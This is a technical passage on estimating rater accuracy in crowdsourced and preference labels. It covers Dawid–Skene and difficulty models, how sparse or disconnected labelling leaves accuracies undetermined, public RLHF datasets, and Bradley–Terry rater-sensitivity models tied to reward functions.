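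The model also overstates the probability that the labels are correct. When all three raters agree, it estimates a 0.5% chance that they are wrong. The real chance is 4.4%, because unanimous mistakes cluster on the hard messages. Labelling more messages would only narrow the model's estimates around the wrong values.

The second effect appears when raters receive different kinds of item. In the same example, a rater whose messages are 80% easy will be right 91% of the time, and an equally able colleague whose messages are 80% hard will be right 69% of the time. A hierarchical model treats this gap as a difference in ability, so it overestimates how much raters vary and pools their estimates too little. Assigning items at random prevents this effect but not the first.

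Phrase Detectives may have had both problems. Chamberlain, Poesio and Kruschwitz (2016) report in *Phrase Detectives Corpus 1.0* that players agreed less on encyclopedia articles than on stories. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 among players and from 0.88 to 0.93 among experts. Players who preferred articles would look weaker than players who preferred stories. Paun and colleagues could not fit their difficulty models to this dataset, so they could not separate the effect of harder texts from that of weaker players.

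To see whether difficulty matters in real labels, Han and colleagues fitted 18 models to two datasets. The fullest model gives each rater one ability $\alpha$ for positive items and another for negative ones, and subtracts the item's difficulty $\beta_i$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \lambda_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta_i(\alpha_{jk} - \beta_i)}}$$

The number $\delta_i$ determines how sharply the item separates able raters from weak ones, and $\lambda_i$ is the chance of getting it right by guessing. Removing features one by one produces the simpler models, including Dawid–Skene. Because difficulty is subtracted, an able rater's accuracy can fall below 50% on a very hard item if guessing is unlikely to succeed. GLAD does not allow such a drop.

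Han and colleagues then simulated new labels from each fitted model and compared them with the real ones by how many positive labels each rater gave and how many each item received. A $p$-value near zero means that the model almost never produces data like the real data.

| Model | X-rays, by rater | X-rays, by item | Crowd, by rater | Crowd, by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | 0.462 | below 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
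| With difficulty | 0.468 | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| With difficulty and $\delta$ | 0.046 | 0.289 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Full model | 0.120 | 0.010 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

On the dental X-rays, which five dentists had all examined, Dawid–Skene reproduced each dentist's habits but predicted too many split votes. The dentists agreed more often than a model with independent errors allows, as would happen if some X-rays were harder than others for all of them. Adding difficulty to the model corrected the fit. The paper reports that three models pass both checks on the X-rays, but at the usual threshold of 0.05 only the one with difficulty alone does.

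On the crowd's entailment labels, none of the 18 models reproduced the votes per item (the highest $p$-value was 0.011). The crowd workers outnumbered the dentists, labelled far fewer items each and included more spammers, so a model may need to describe the raters better as well as the items. On both datasets, the model that best predicted labels left out one at a time failed the check on items. On the crowd data, that model assumed no differences between raters.

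Han and colleagues conclude that Dawid–Skene gives biased results. Their checks show that the model is wrong about how votes are distributed across items, but they did not compare the estimated accuracies with known ones, so the size of the bias in estimates for real raters is still unmeasured. They also used fixed priors for the rater and item parameters, so they did not test how item difficulty interacts with a population distribution of raters learned from the data.

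Only one model in Paun and colleagues' comparison accounts for both raters and item difficulty. It predicted hidden labels slightly better than the hierarchical Dawid–Skene model on word senses, slightly worse on entailment and about equally well on event order. It recovered no more true labels on any of the three tasks, even though each item had ten labels from which to estimate its difficulty.

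## What too few labels leave undetermined

Three of the four datasets in Paun and colleagues' comparison had ten labels for every item. Preference data is usually much sparser. Raters may give few labels each, items may get only one label, raters may seldom label the same items, or there may be few raters. A hierarchical model produces an estimate for every rater in all these cases, so an analyst has to work out how much of each estimate comes from the labels and how much from the prior.

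### Few labels from each rater

Take again a population of raters with a mean accuracy of 75% and $\kappa = 20$, so that accuracies have a standard deviation of 9.4 points. If each rater answers five check questions, 27% of them get all five right and 36% get four right. Their partially pooled estimates are 80% and 76%, so nearly two thirds of the workforce has one of two almost equal estimates. Across all raters, the estimates have a standard deviation of only 4.2 points, because pooling reduces their variance to

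$$\text{Var}(\hat p_j) = \frac{n}{n+\kappa}\,\text{Var}(p_j)$$

This narrow range means that the model cannot rank the raters, whose accuracy may still differ. Suppose a developer compares two raters chosen at random and picks the one with the higher estimate, tossing a coin if the estimates are equal. After five questions each, the developer picks the more accurate rater about 64% of the time. This rises to roughly 75% with 20 questions, 82% with 50 and 90% with 200.

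Pooling doesn't change the ranking of raters when they all answer the same number of questions, but it improves the ranking when the numbers differ. For example, a rater with 3 correct answers out of 3 gets an estimate of 78%, which is lower than the 83% for a rater with 85 out of 100.

### One label per item

Without check questions, a rater's accuracy shows only in agreement with other raters. If nobody else labels the same items, there is nothing to compare. With two equally common classes and a single accuracy $p$, the probability that a rater calls a message harmful is

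$$\tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\,(1-p) = \tfrac12$$

If each item has only one label and its two possible answers are equally likely to be correct, the raters' accuracies cancel out of the likelihood. Any set of $N$ labels then has probability $(1/2)^N$ whatever those accuracies are, so the posterior is identical to the prior. Even a million labels would not change the estimates for individual raters or the estimated mean and spread of the population. *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2017) accordingly treats one label per item as the case in which accuracy cannot be estimated. The software gives no warning when this happens. A model whose prior centres on 75% will report 75% for every rater, with an interval around it, and the only sign of trouble is that the results match the prior.

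When one class is more common than the other, an analyst can estimate a rater's accuracy from how often the rater uses each label, but only by assuming that the rater errs equally often on both classes. If 10% of messages are harmful, a rater who is right 80% of the time on both classes labels 26% of messages "harmful". A rater who applies that label at random to 26% of messages would look the same. In preference data with the responses in random order, the classes are equally common, so a rater who errs equally often on both picks the first response half the time, whatever their accuracy. Information about accuracy then has to come from outside the Dawid–Skene model, for example from a reward model that connects items through their content.

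A second label on the item helps, but less than a check question would. Let $a = 2p-1$ be the rescaled accuracy of the rater in question and $b$ that of a partner whose accuracy is known. The information that a shared item gives about $a$, as a fraction of what a check question gives, is

$$\frac{b^2(1-a^2)}{1-a^2b^2}$$

If both raters are right 75% of the time, $a$ and $b$ are 0.5 and the fraction is 20%. The table extends the calculation to more labels, with every rater still right 75% of the time.

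| Labels on the item | Information per label, compared with a check question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 83% |

Twenty labels, each on an item that one other person has labelled, measure a rater's error about as well as four check questions. In the population above, that rater's own record gets a weight of 17%, instead of the 50% it would get with 20 check questions.

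### Who shares items with whom

Two labels per item also have to come from the right combinations of raters. Each rater can be drawn as a dot, with a line between any two who have labelled the same items. With enough shared items, each line fixes the product of the two raters' rescaled accuracies, $c_{ij} = a_i a_j$.

Suppose four raters share items in a ring, so that rater 1 shares items with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1. If we multiply $a_1$ and $a_3$ by any number $t$ and divide $a_2$ and $a_4$ by $t$, the product for each pair of neighbours stays the same. For example, if the raters are right 90%, 80%, 90% and 80% of the time, each pair of neighbours agrees on 74% of items. Accuracies of 80%, 90%, 80% and 90% predict the same agreement, as does an accuracy of about 85% for all four raters. Collecting more labels from the same pairs would not tell us which solution is right.

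In a ring of five, the alternation fails because two neighbours end up with the same factor, and their product changes. The products then determine the accuracies:

$$a_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{34}\,c_{51}}{c_{23}\,c_{45}}$$

*Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2019) proves that a connected group of raters needs a cycle of odd length to fix its accuracies, and that one such cycle is enough for the whole group. The three-rater formula is the shortest case. Once one accuracy is known, the others can be calculated by following the lines between raters, since $a_j = c_{ij}/a_i$. The group also needs an assumption, such as a positive average $a$, to exclude the mirror solution, in which every $a$ has the opposite sign. If the raters form several unconnected groups, each group needs its own odd cycle and its own assumption.

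Without an odd cycle, the raters divide into two groups, and each rater shares items only with raters in the other group. An ordinary labelling plan can produce this. If every comparison goes to one expert and one crowd worker, no number of labels will show which group is more accurate. The same is true if a single AI judge labels everything and each person labels different items.

Partial pooling would hide the problem. Suppose experts are right 90% of the time, crowd workers are right 80% of the time, and each item is labeled by one of each. Every pair then agrees on 74% of items, and a population of equally accurate raters would fit these labels perfectly. A hierarchical model would tend to estimate everyone's accuracy at about 85%. Any item with three labels creates a triangle of raters who each share an item with the other two, so this failure can occur only where no item has more than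 two labels.

An odd cycle is of little use if the raters share few items. With $n$ shared items, the estimate of $c$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{(1-c^2)/n}$. For two raters who are right 80% and 70% of the time, $c$ is 0.24, and ten shared items give it a standard error of 0.31. In about 32% of such samples, the two would agree on five items or fewer, making the estimated $c$ zero or negative. The three-rater formula would then usually give no sensible answer for a third rater. If the third rater is right 90% of the time and each pair shares a separate set of items, the formula's estimate of that rater's accuracy has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 100 items per pair and 3 points with 1,000.

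Short odd cycles are better than long ones. The error bound that Ma and colleagues derive grows as a certain eigenvalue of the graph shrinks, and this eigenvalue is zero when the graph has no odd cycle. If every line has equal overlap, the eigenvalue is 1 for a triangle, 0.38 for a cycle of five and 0.12 for a cycle of nine.

In real crowds, workers overlap unevenly, though the overlap is sometimes greater than published figures suggest. The same paper reports an average of fewer than 2.5 partners per worker for the entailment dataset, but every item there has ten labels, so each worker must have at least nine partners.

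### Few raters

With few raters, the population they come from remains uncertain even if each rater's error is known exactly. The sample variance of $J$ values drawn from a normal distribution has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(J-1)}$, which is 71% for 5 raters, 32% for 20 and 10% for 200.

This uncertainty affects how much the model should pool. Suppose five raters' accuracies have a standard deviation of 9.4 points. A 95% interval for the population's standard deviation then runs from about 6 to 27 points, which corresponds to a $\kappa$ from 57 down to 1.5. For a rater with 20 check questions, the right weight for their own record could be anywhere from 26% to 93%. With 200 raters, it would be between about 45% and 55%.

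Collecting more labels from the same few people does not help to estimate how much raters vary across the population. Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025) argue in *QuMAB* that sparse and disjoint labelling makes consensus labels unreliable, and they built two datasets with many labels per rater. Ten people each judged 4,300 city photographs for the first, and 13 people each labelled the emotion in 970 to 5,202 video clips for the second. Such data is good for studying individuals, but with so few raters, the variance across the population would still be uncertain by 47% in the first dataset and 41% in the second.

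Sometimes the raters' scores vary no more than they would by chance. The best-fitting spread is then zero, and plug-in empirical Bayes gives every rater the same accuracy. All votes then count equally, so with two classes and a single accuracy per rater, the model reduces to a majority vote. The table shows roughly how often this happens when the raters do differ, with $\kappa = 20$ as before.

| Number of raters | 5 check questions each | 20 check questions each |
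|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 28% |
| 20 | 34% | 5% |
| 200 | 5% | Almost never |

Full Bayesian sampling avoids the collapse, but when the labels contain little information about the spread, the result depends on the prior. In *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023) used this dependence to check their hierarchical model. When they reduced the scale of its prior from 0.25 to 0.01, its results moved close to those of an unweighted vote.

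Other analysts adjust a fixed prior by hand, which is unnecessary with a hierarchical model. Wei, Zeng and Yin (2017), in *Multi-Label Annotation Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, simulated raters who tagged music, emails and images. They gave each rater's accuracy a Beta(12, 1) prior when items had fewer than two labels on average, Beta(6, 1) when they had fewer than four, and Beta(4, 1) otherwise. These priors have means of 92%, 86% and 80%, so the same raters have a higher prior accuracy when fewer of them label each item. This is hard to justify, especially since only the best of the three rater types in the simulation reached 92%.

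### Limits on every method

Theoretical lower bounds show how much of this a better algorithm could overcome. Bonald and Combes consider raters who each label a random share $\alpha$ of the items. To estimate every rater's $a$ to within $\varepsilon$, any method needs a number of items of at least the order of

$$\frac{1-r}{\alpha^2\, r^4\, \varepsilon^2}$$

where $r$ measures how reliable the best available partners are. Two raters both label a given item with probability $\alpha^2$, so the bound is really a requirement on the number of items that a pair shares. If each rater labels half as large a share of the items, the developer needs four times as many items and each rater has to give twice as many labels. Halving the permitted error also requires four times as many items. A second bound concerns the mirror solution, which becomes harder to exclude as the sum of the raters' $a$ values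 approaches zero.

Bonald and Combes's method matches these bounds up to constants and a logarithmic term, so no other estimator could do much better in the worst case. A well-specified population model can do better on average, but only if one can infer from the labels what typical raters are like.

A separate limit applies to recovering the true labels, however well the analyst knows each rater's accuracy. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that, for $n$ raters of fairly low ability, the share of wrong labels cannot fall faster than $e^{-Cn\bar\nu}$, where $\bar\nu$ is the average of $a^2$ and $C$ is a constant. With two raters known to be right 75% of the time, 25% of the inferred labels are still wrong, because split votes have to be settled at random. Three such raters reduce the error to 16% and five to 10%. *Analysis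 of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) derives a bound under looser assumptions, including about how many labels each rater gives, and reports that the errors of actual estimates closely resembled it.

### Experiments with sparse labels

Braylan and colleagues propose several tests that a model should pass before anyone relies on it. One compares results on simulated data with two labels per item and with six. Their model's estimates of rater reliability clustered tightly around the prior with two labels and spread out with six. This happened for both two-class labels and ranked lists. The result confirms that the model shrinks its estimates when labels are scarce, but it doesn't establish that the estimates are accurate.

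The accuracy tests used 288 simulated datasets with 300 or 400 items and 10 to 28 raters, of whom 30 to 50% labelled each item. The table gives the results for two-class labels. The percentages are the share of items labelled correctly, and the correlation is between the raters' estimated and true errors.

| Raters' error rates | Majority vote, under 5 labels per item | Weighted model | Correlation | Majority vote, 5 or more labels per item | Weighted model | Correlation |
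|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 86.3% | 85.8% | 0.58 | 92.2% | 94.3% | 0.89 |
| Concentrated in the middle | 84.3% | 83.1% | 0.38 | 91.7% | 92.3% | 0.87 |
| Mostly low | 94.7% | 94.8% | 0.22 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 0.85 |
| Mostly high | 68.6% | 66.4% | 0.35 | 76.2% | 75.4% | 0.74 |

With three or four labels per item, weighting the raters did slightly worse than a majority vote in three of the four settings, and on ranked lists it did worse in all four. With five or more labels it usually helped, except where most raters performed poorly. Every dataset had at least 90 labels per rater on average, so the problem was too few labels per item. This also means that shrinkage does not fully protect a model, which should do no worse than a majority vote when it has little information about the raters.

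Some of the shortfall probably comes from the model rather than the data. The paper gives the range of error rates as 0 to 100%, but the majority vote could not have scored so well with that range, so the error rates most likely stopped at 50%. The second row would then describe raters with a mean accuracy of 75% and a standard deviation of 9.4 points, the same as in the calculations above. By those calculations, 90 labels on three-label items provide about as much information as 32 check questions, which would allow a correlation of nearly 0.8 instead of 0.38. Part of the difference arises because the model also has to estimate the other raters' accuracies. It also estimates a difficulty for each item, although all items in the two-class simulation are equally difficult.

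### What public preference datasets contain

Fitting a rater model requires knowing who gave each label and having several labels on at least some items. Few public preference datasets provide both. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) observes that many have diverse raters, but that each rater judges a different set of responses.

The figures below for HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) describe the rater information in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. The other rows come from the datasets' own papers, *HelpSteer* (2023) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). A dash marks a figure missing from these sources.

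| Dataset | Raters | Labels per rater | Labels per item | Rater identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | About 1,470 on average | 1 | No |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Median 19 | 1 | Yes |
| HelpSteer | About 200 | About 190 on average | 1, after review | – |
| HelpSteer2 | – | – | 3 to 5 | No |
| MultiPref | 227 | About 184 on average | 4 | Yes |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 | – | 3 to 5 | – |
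| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median 67 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Yes |

HH-RLHF and PRISM have one rater per prompt, so a Dawid–Skene model can learn nothing about the raters' accuracy from either dataset, even though PRISM identifies which rater gave each label.

MultiPref suits these models best. Two experts and two crowd workers judged each of its 10,461 comparisons, so every comparison contains triangles. Each comparison has six pairs of raters, but there are 25,651 possible pairs, so two raters share only 2.4 comparisons on average if assignment is random. Estimation is still possible because each rater overlaps with many others, which gives about 550 chances to agree or disagree. By the earlier table, an average rater's 184 labels are worth roughly 87 check questions. Estimates for raters with far fewer labels rest on less evidence, and Huang and colleagues trace the lowest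 reliability scores in MultiPref to these raters.

Researchers can also remove the overlap themselves. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes an experiment that kept one of the four labels for each MultiPref comparison, to imitate how developers normally collect feedback. Because each comparison has only one label, the resulting training set contains no information about rater accuracy under the Dawid–Skene model.

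HelpSteer2 has the opposite problem: it has several labels per pair but does not identify the raters. If raters receive items at random, their labels agree as often as they would if every rater had the average accuracy. An analyst can therefore estimate the average accuracy but not how much it varies between raters, so complete pooling is the only option. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list in place of the rater's identity. They found differences between positions, but one position may contain labels from many people.

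Overlapping labels can be misleading if they were selected for agreement. HelpSteer3-Preference calculates its overall preference from the three labels that agree most, and leaves out samples where even those three differ widely. A rater model fitted only to the labels kept by such a rule would overestimate the raters' accuracy. For example, when five raters choose between two options, at least three always agree, so the three labels kept would always match and every rater would appear perfect.

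*Cultivating Pluralism* calls Community Alignment the first preference dataset in which several raters label the same prompt, although MultiPref and HelpSteer2 already had several labels per pair. In Community Alignment, only the opening prompts have labels from several raters, because the raters wrote the later prompts themselves. If each of the 2,582 shared prompts had ten labels, each rater would have labeled about seven of them on average. Those seven labels would give roughly as much information about a rater's error as six check questions, far less than the median of 67 labels per rater suggests.

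### Restoring the missing information

Check questions, which have known answers, measure raters directly and also resolve the ambiguities that remain when raters only share items with each other. An answer key is equivalent to an extra rater with $a = 1$ who shares items with everyone who has answered check questions. In the ring of four raters, giving one person 100 check questions would determine that person's accuracy to within about three points. The shared items would then determine the other three raters' accuracies, and the mirror solution would be ruled out. In principle, it is enough to give check questions to one rater in each connected group, but errors build up along the chain, so it is better to spread the questions across raters.

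Preference questions with settled answers are hard to find. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, leaving aside cases with only ties or slight preferences. Pairs with settled answers are therefore likely to be easier than average, so scores on them will tend to be too high.

Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to find suitable questions. In experiments on Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies, these questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the attention checks common in surveys. The researchers also analysed bonuses that depend on $n$ check questions, when raters adjust their effort in response. The gap between the developer's result and the ideal one then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, so going from 25 questions to 100 would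 leave about 42% of the gap.

Developers can combine known answers with ordinary labels in one model. Braylan and colleagues did this with known answers for a tenth of the items in their datasets, and report that it helped most where labels were sparse or many raters performed poorly.

Planned overlap needs no answer key. Ibrahim and Fu suggest designating two raters, $\ell$ and $r$, who label some of the items that other people have labelled and also share items with each other. If raters $m$ and $n$ have no items in common, their missing product follows from three that are available:

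$$c_{mn} = \frac{c_{mr}\,c_{n\ell}}{c_{\ell r}}$$

One designated rater would not be enough, because a star-shaped graph has no odd cycle. Two designated raters can form a triangle with every other rater. To estimate whole confusion matrices, Ibrahim and Fu's full method reconstructs the missing tables. It needs many more shared items when the available tables are nearly uninformative, so the designated raters should be among the most accurate.

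A developer can also ask the same person to label an item twice. If the person's errors are independent each time, the two labels give $a^2$ directly, which Ma and colleagues note is absent from ordinary crowd data. But repeat labels can't reveal a bias that the person holds on both occasions, so they give only an upper limit on accuracy.

To compare these options, suppose 40 raters have time for 100 labels each. Their accuracies come from the same population as before, and the developer knows its mean and spread.

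| Plan | Different comparisons labelled | Worth, in check questions per rater | Typical error in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every comparison once | 4,000 | 0 | 9.4 points |
| Spend 20 labels per rater on comparisons that four people label | 3,400 | About 9 | 7.8 points |
| Give everyone the same 20 comparisons | 3,220 | Nearly 20 | 6.7 points |
| Give everyone 20 check questions | 3,200 | 20 | 6.7 points |
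| Label every comparison twice, with varied partners | 2,000 | About 20 | 6.7 points |

The overlap plans look slightly better here than they would in practice, because the calculation treats the other raters' accuracies as known and their errors as independent. Labelling everything twice is an inefficient way to measure raters, since it takes 1,200 more comparisons than check questions do. Giving everyone the same 20 comparisons is almost as good as 20 check questions and doesn't require settled answers, but it works poorly when most raters share a bias. Combining ten check questions with ten common comparisons would measure the raters about as well, and the check questions could expose a shared bias if it also affects clear cases.

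## Rater reliability in preference comparisons

The Dawid–Skene model cannot be used to estimate rater reliability from a dataset with one label per item. But a reward function scores all responses by the same rules, so an analyst can check how closely each rater's choices follow the scores, even if no two raters judged the same pair.

### Two ways to describe a rater

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards, so all raters are alike. A common extension gives each rater $j$ a sensitivity $\beta_j$, which multiplies the gap:

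$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_j (r_A - r_B)}}$$

With a gap of 1, a rater with $\beta = 2$ prefers the better response 88% of the time, and one with $\beta = 0.5$ prefers it 62% of the time. A rater with $\beta = 0$ is guessing. Many papers call $\beta$ the rater's rationality.

The other extension mixes informed choices with coin flips. With probability $q_j$ the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, and otherwise picks at random:

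$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ prefers A}) = q_j\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} + (1-q_j)\,\frac12$$

A rater with $q = 0.53$ behaves like a rater with $\beta = 0.5$ when the gap is 1, but the two models' predictions differ when the gap is larger. The table shows how often each rater prefers the better response.

| Gap in reward | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | $\beta = 0.5$ | $q = 0.53$ |
|---|---|---|---|
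| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 56% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 70% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 76% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 98% | 76% |

Low sensitivity causes mistakes mainly on close comparisons, whereas random guessing is equally common on obvious ones. The rater with $q = 0.53$ guesses on 47% of comparisons and gets half of those wrong, so their error rate is 23.5% even on the most obvious pairs.

Choosing the wrong model can badly distort the estimate of a rater's sensitivity, $\beta$. Suppose a rater has $\beta = 2$ but chooses at random on one comparison in ten. Half of the comparisons have a gap of 1 and half have a gap of 5. Without the random choices, the rater would almost never make a mistake on the pairs with a gap of 5, so a model with only $\beta$ can fit those mistakes only by lowering it. The best fit is $\beta = 0.79$, which implies 69% accuracy on the pairs with a gap of 1, where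 the rater is actually right 84% of the time. A model could include both $\beta$ and a lapse rate, but most raters give too few labels to estimate the two separately.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced a well-known version of the mixture called Crowd-BT. Each rater has a probability $\eta_j$ of agreeing with the true preference, which itself follows the Bradley–Terry model:

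$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ prefers A}) = \eta_j\,P(\text{A beats B}) + (1-\eta_j)\,P(\text{B beats A})$$

Substituting $q_j = 2\eta_j - 1$ turns the Crowd-BT formula into the coin-flip formula, so the two models are identical for raters with $\eta_j$ of at least 0.5. Crowd-BT also allows values below 0.5, and a rater with $\eta_j$ near zero reliably prefers the worse response. The sensitivity model can also represent such raters if $\beta$ is allowed to be negative, as Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) propose in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*.

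Jin and colleagues compared the approaches on simulated rankings of 20 items by nine raters, three of whom could be more accurate than the rest. The scores below measure how well the estimated order matches the true one, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Sensitivity of the three raters | Sensitivity of the other six | Comparisons per rater | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Sensitivity model |
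|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 76 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 304 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 76 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 304 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Modelling the raters helped a great deal when they differed, but hurt slightly when they were alike and gave few comparisons. The choice between the two rater models barely affected the ranking, although the simulated data came from the sensitivity model.

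The gain was smaller on a real task. Chen and colleagues asked 624 crowd workers which of two texts was harder to read, and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 texts. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. It estimated that about half of the workers were perfect, with $\eta = 1$, although each had given only about 20 labels. This happened because Crowd-BT had no population model to pull extreme estimates towards the average.

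### How a reward function connects raters

Suppose one rater judges answers about cooking and another judges answers about travel. In every pair, one answer contains a factual error and the two are otherwise equally good. The first rater prefers the correct answer 88% of the time and the second 62% of the time. If an error lowers the reward by the same amount $w$ in both subjects, then $\beta_1 w = 2$ and $\beta_2 w = 0.5$. The first rater is therefore four times as sensitive as the second, whatever the value of $w$, even though the raters have no items in common.

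Real reward models use many more features. In the linear version that Liu and colleagues describe in their statistical survey, the reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the prompt and response. LLaMA 7B, for example, computes 4,096 features. All raters' comparisons help to estimate the weights, and each rater's sensitivity then depends on how closely their choices follow the weighted sum.

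This works only because the reward function has to apply the same rules to every comparison. If the reward gap for each pair could take any value, the model could match every label, and one label per item would again give no information about the raters. A large reward model can come close to this by memorising the labels, errors included, so every rater seems to agree with it. An analyst can avoid the problem by judging each rater against a reward model trained on other raters' labels.

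### Fixing the scale

The choices determine only the product of sensitivity and reward gap, as with ability and difficulty in GLAD. Two raters with sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 judging a gap of 1 have the same choice probabilities as raters with sensitivities of 4 and 1 judging a gap of 0.5. An estimate of $\beta = 2$ can therefore be interpreted only after the analyst fixes the scale, and estimates from two separately trained reward models are not comparable.

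One solution is to set the average of $\log\beta$ to zero, so that a typical rater has a sensitivity of 1. Another is to fix the spread of the rewards. A third is to fix the scores of some items at known values. In *E3mo-Bench*, Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the emotions in pairs of videos, and fixed the scores of 383 videos using earlier ratings. Their model is a version of the coin-flip mixture that allows ties. When they let the fixed scores vary as a check, the new estimates closely matched the original scores.

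In principle, the data can determine the mixture model's scale, because a rater's accuracy on obvious pairs reveals $q$. Close pairs aren't enough, because raters with different guessing rates can produce nearly identical results on them. A rater who guesses half the time prefers the better response 54.9% of the time when the gap is 0.4, and a rater who never guesses does so 55.0% of the time when the gap is 0.2.

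Two ambiguities remain. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the model's predictions, so Chen and colleagues make the rewards sum to zero or compare every item with an imaginary one whose reward is fixed. If the model allows negative sensitivities, reversing the sign of every sensitivity and reward also leaves the predictions unchanged. Jin and colleagues choose between these two solutions by starting every rater's sensitivity at 1, on the assumption that most raters are trustworthy.

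Chen and colleagues simulated a case where that assumption fails, with raters who agreed with the true preference only a third of the time on average. Crowd-BT ordered 11% of pairs correctly, nearly reversing the true order. Using each rater's score on five pairs with known answers as the initial estimate of their reliability raised this to 90%.

### A population of sensitivities

A hierarchical model draws each rater's sensitivity from a population:

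$$\log\beta_j \sim \text{Normal}(m,\ s)$$

The logarithm keeps $\beta$ positive and makes sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 equally far from 1. Setting $m = 0$ fixes the scale, and the model estimates $s$ from all raters' choices. With $s = 0.5$, nine in ten raters have a sensitivity between 0.44 and 2.3.

How far the model shrinks a rater's estimate depends on which comparisons the rater made as well as how many. If the rewards are known, the information that a comparison with reward gap $\Delta$ gives about $\log\beta$ is $(\beta\Delta)^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the rater prefers the better response. The table shows the approximate weight of a typical rater's own record after 20 comparisons, with $s = 0.5$.

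| Gap in reward | Typical rater prefers the better response | Weight of the rater's own record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 45% |

Comparisons that a typical rater gets right about nine times in ten are the most informative for estimating a rater's error. Accuracy varies little between raters on the closest pairs, where all of them are close to guessing, or on the most obvious ones, where almost all of them are right.

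Suppose a rater prefers the better response in 12 of 20 comparisons with a gap of 1. This record alone gives an estimated sensitivity of 0.41. With the population model, the most probable value is 0.75.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested this kind of shrinkage on feedback about AI, using the 0–100 scores that people gave in PRISM instead of choices between pairs. Raj trained one reward model on everybody's preferences and then fitted a line for each of 1,394 raters:

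$$\text{score} = \text{slope}_j \times \text{reward} + \text{offset}_j + \text{error}$$

The slope resembles a sensitivity, and the offset shows how generous the rater is. The method shrinks both towards the population mean by an amount estimated from the data. The table gives the typical error in predicting scores Raj held back.

| Fit | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
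| A separate slope and offset for each rater | 23.73 |
| Partially pooled slopes and offsets | 23.33 |

Partial pooling predicted better than separate fits for 77% of raters, although most of the total gain came from treating raters individually, with or without pooling. The result also shows that a shared reward function can make data with one rater per prompt, such as PRISM, useful for studying raters.

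The result is weaker evidence about raters' sensitivity than about their generosity. Part of the gain remained when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information, and this part came from the offsets, which represent generosity. The offset cancels in a comparison because the same rater judges both responses. The method also did not change the accuracy of predicted preferences from 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope never changes which response scores higher.

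Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English could replace the individual estimates. After correction for multiple tests, only gender was still linked to the offset, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. A regression on these characteristics would therefore add little to the population model for PRISM.

### Errors in the reward function

A rater's estimated sensitivity measures agreement with the reward function, so mistakes in that function become mistakes about the rater. Suppose two equally careful raters each prefer the better response 88% of the time, and every true gap is 2. The first judges everyday questions, on which the reward model is always right. The second judges medical questions, and the reward model favours the worse response in 30% of those pairs. The second rater's choices agree with the reward model only

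$$0.88 \times 0.7 + 0.12 \times 0.3 = 65\%$$

of the time. If the reward model still reports gaps of 2, the second rater's estimated sensitivity is 0.31 instead of 1.

A rater who makes the same mistakes as the reward model will seem more reliable than they are. If the reward model's errors on medical questions come from overrating long answers, a rater who also overrates them can agree with it 88% of the time and get a sensitivity of 1. The estimates would then rank this biased rater above a careful one, and more labels would not correct the ranking.

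Assigning prompts at random removes the differences in estimated reliability that arise because some raters get easier subjects than others. Every rater's estimate then falls by about the same amount, and fixing the scale cancels the fall. Random assignment doesn't correct the comparison between a careful rater and a biased one. Fitting the rewards and the raters together would include uncertainty about the reward weights in each rater's estimate, but it wouldn't account for a feature that the reward function leaves out.

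Rater errors can be large. Raj's reward model correctly predicted 64% of the choices of people whose data it had not seen, and the remaining 36% must include the model's mistakes as well as the raters'.

### Reliability that depends on the context

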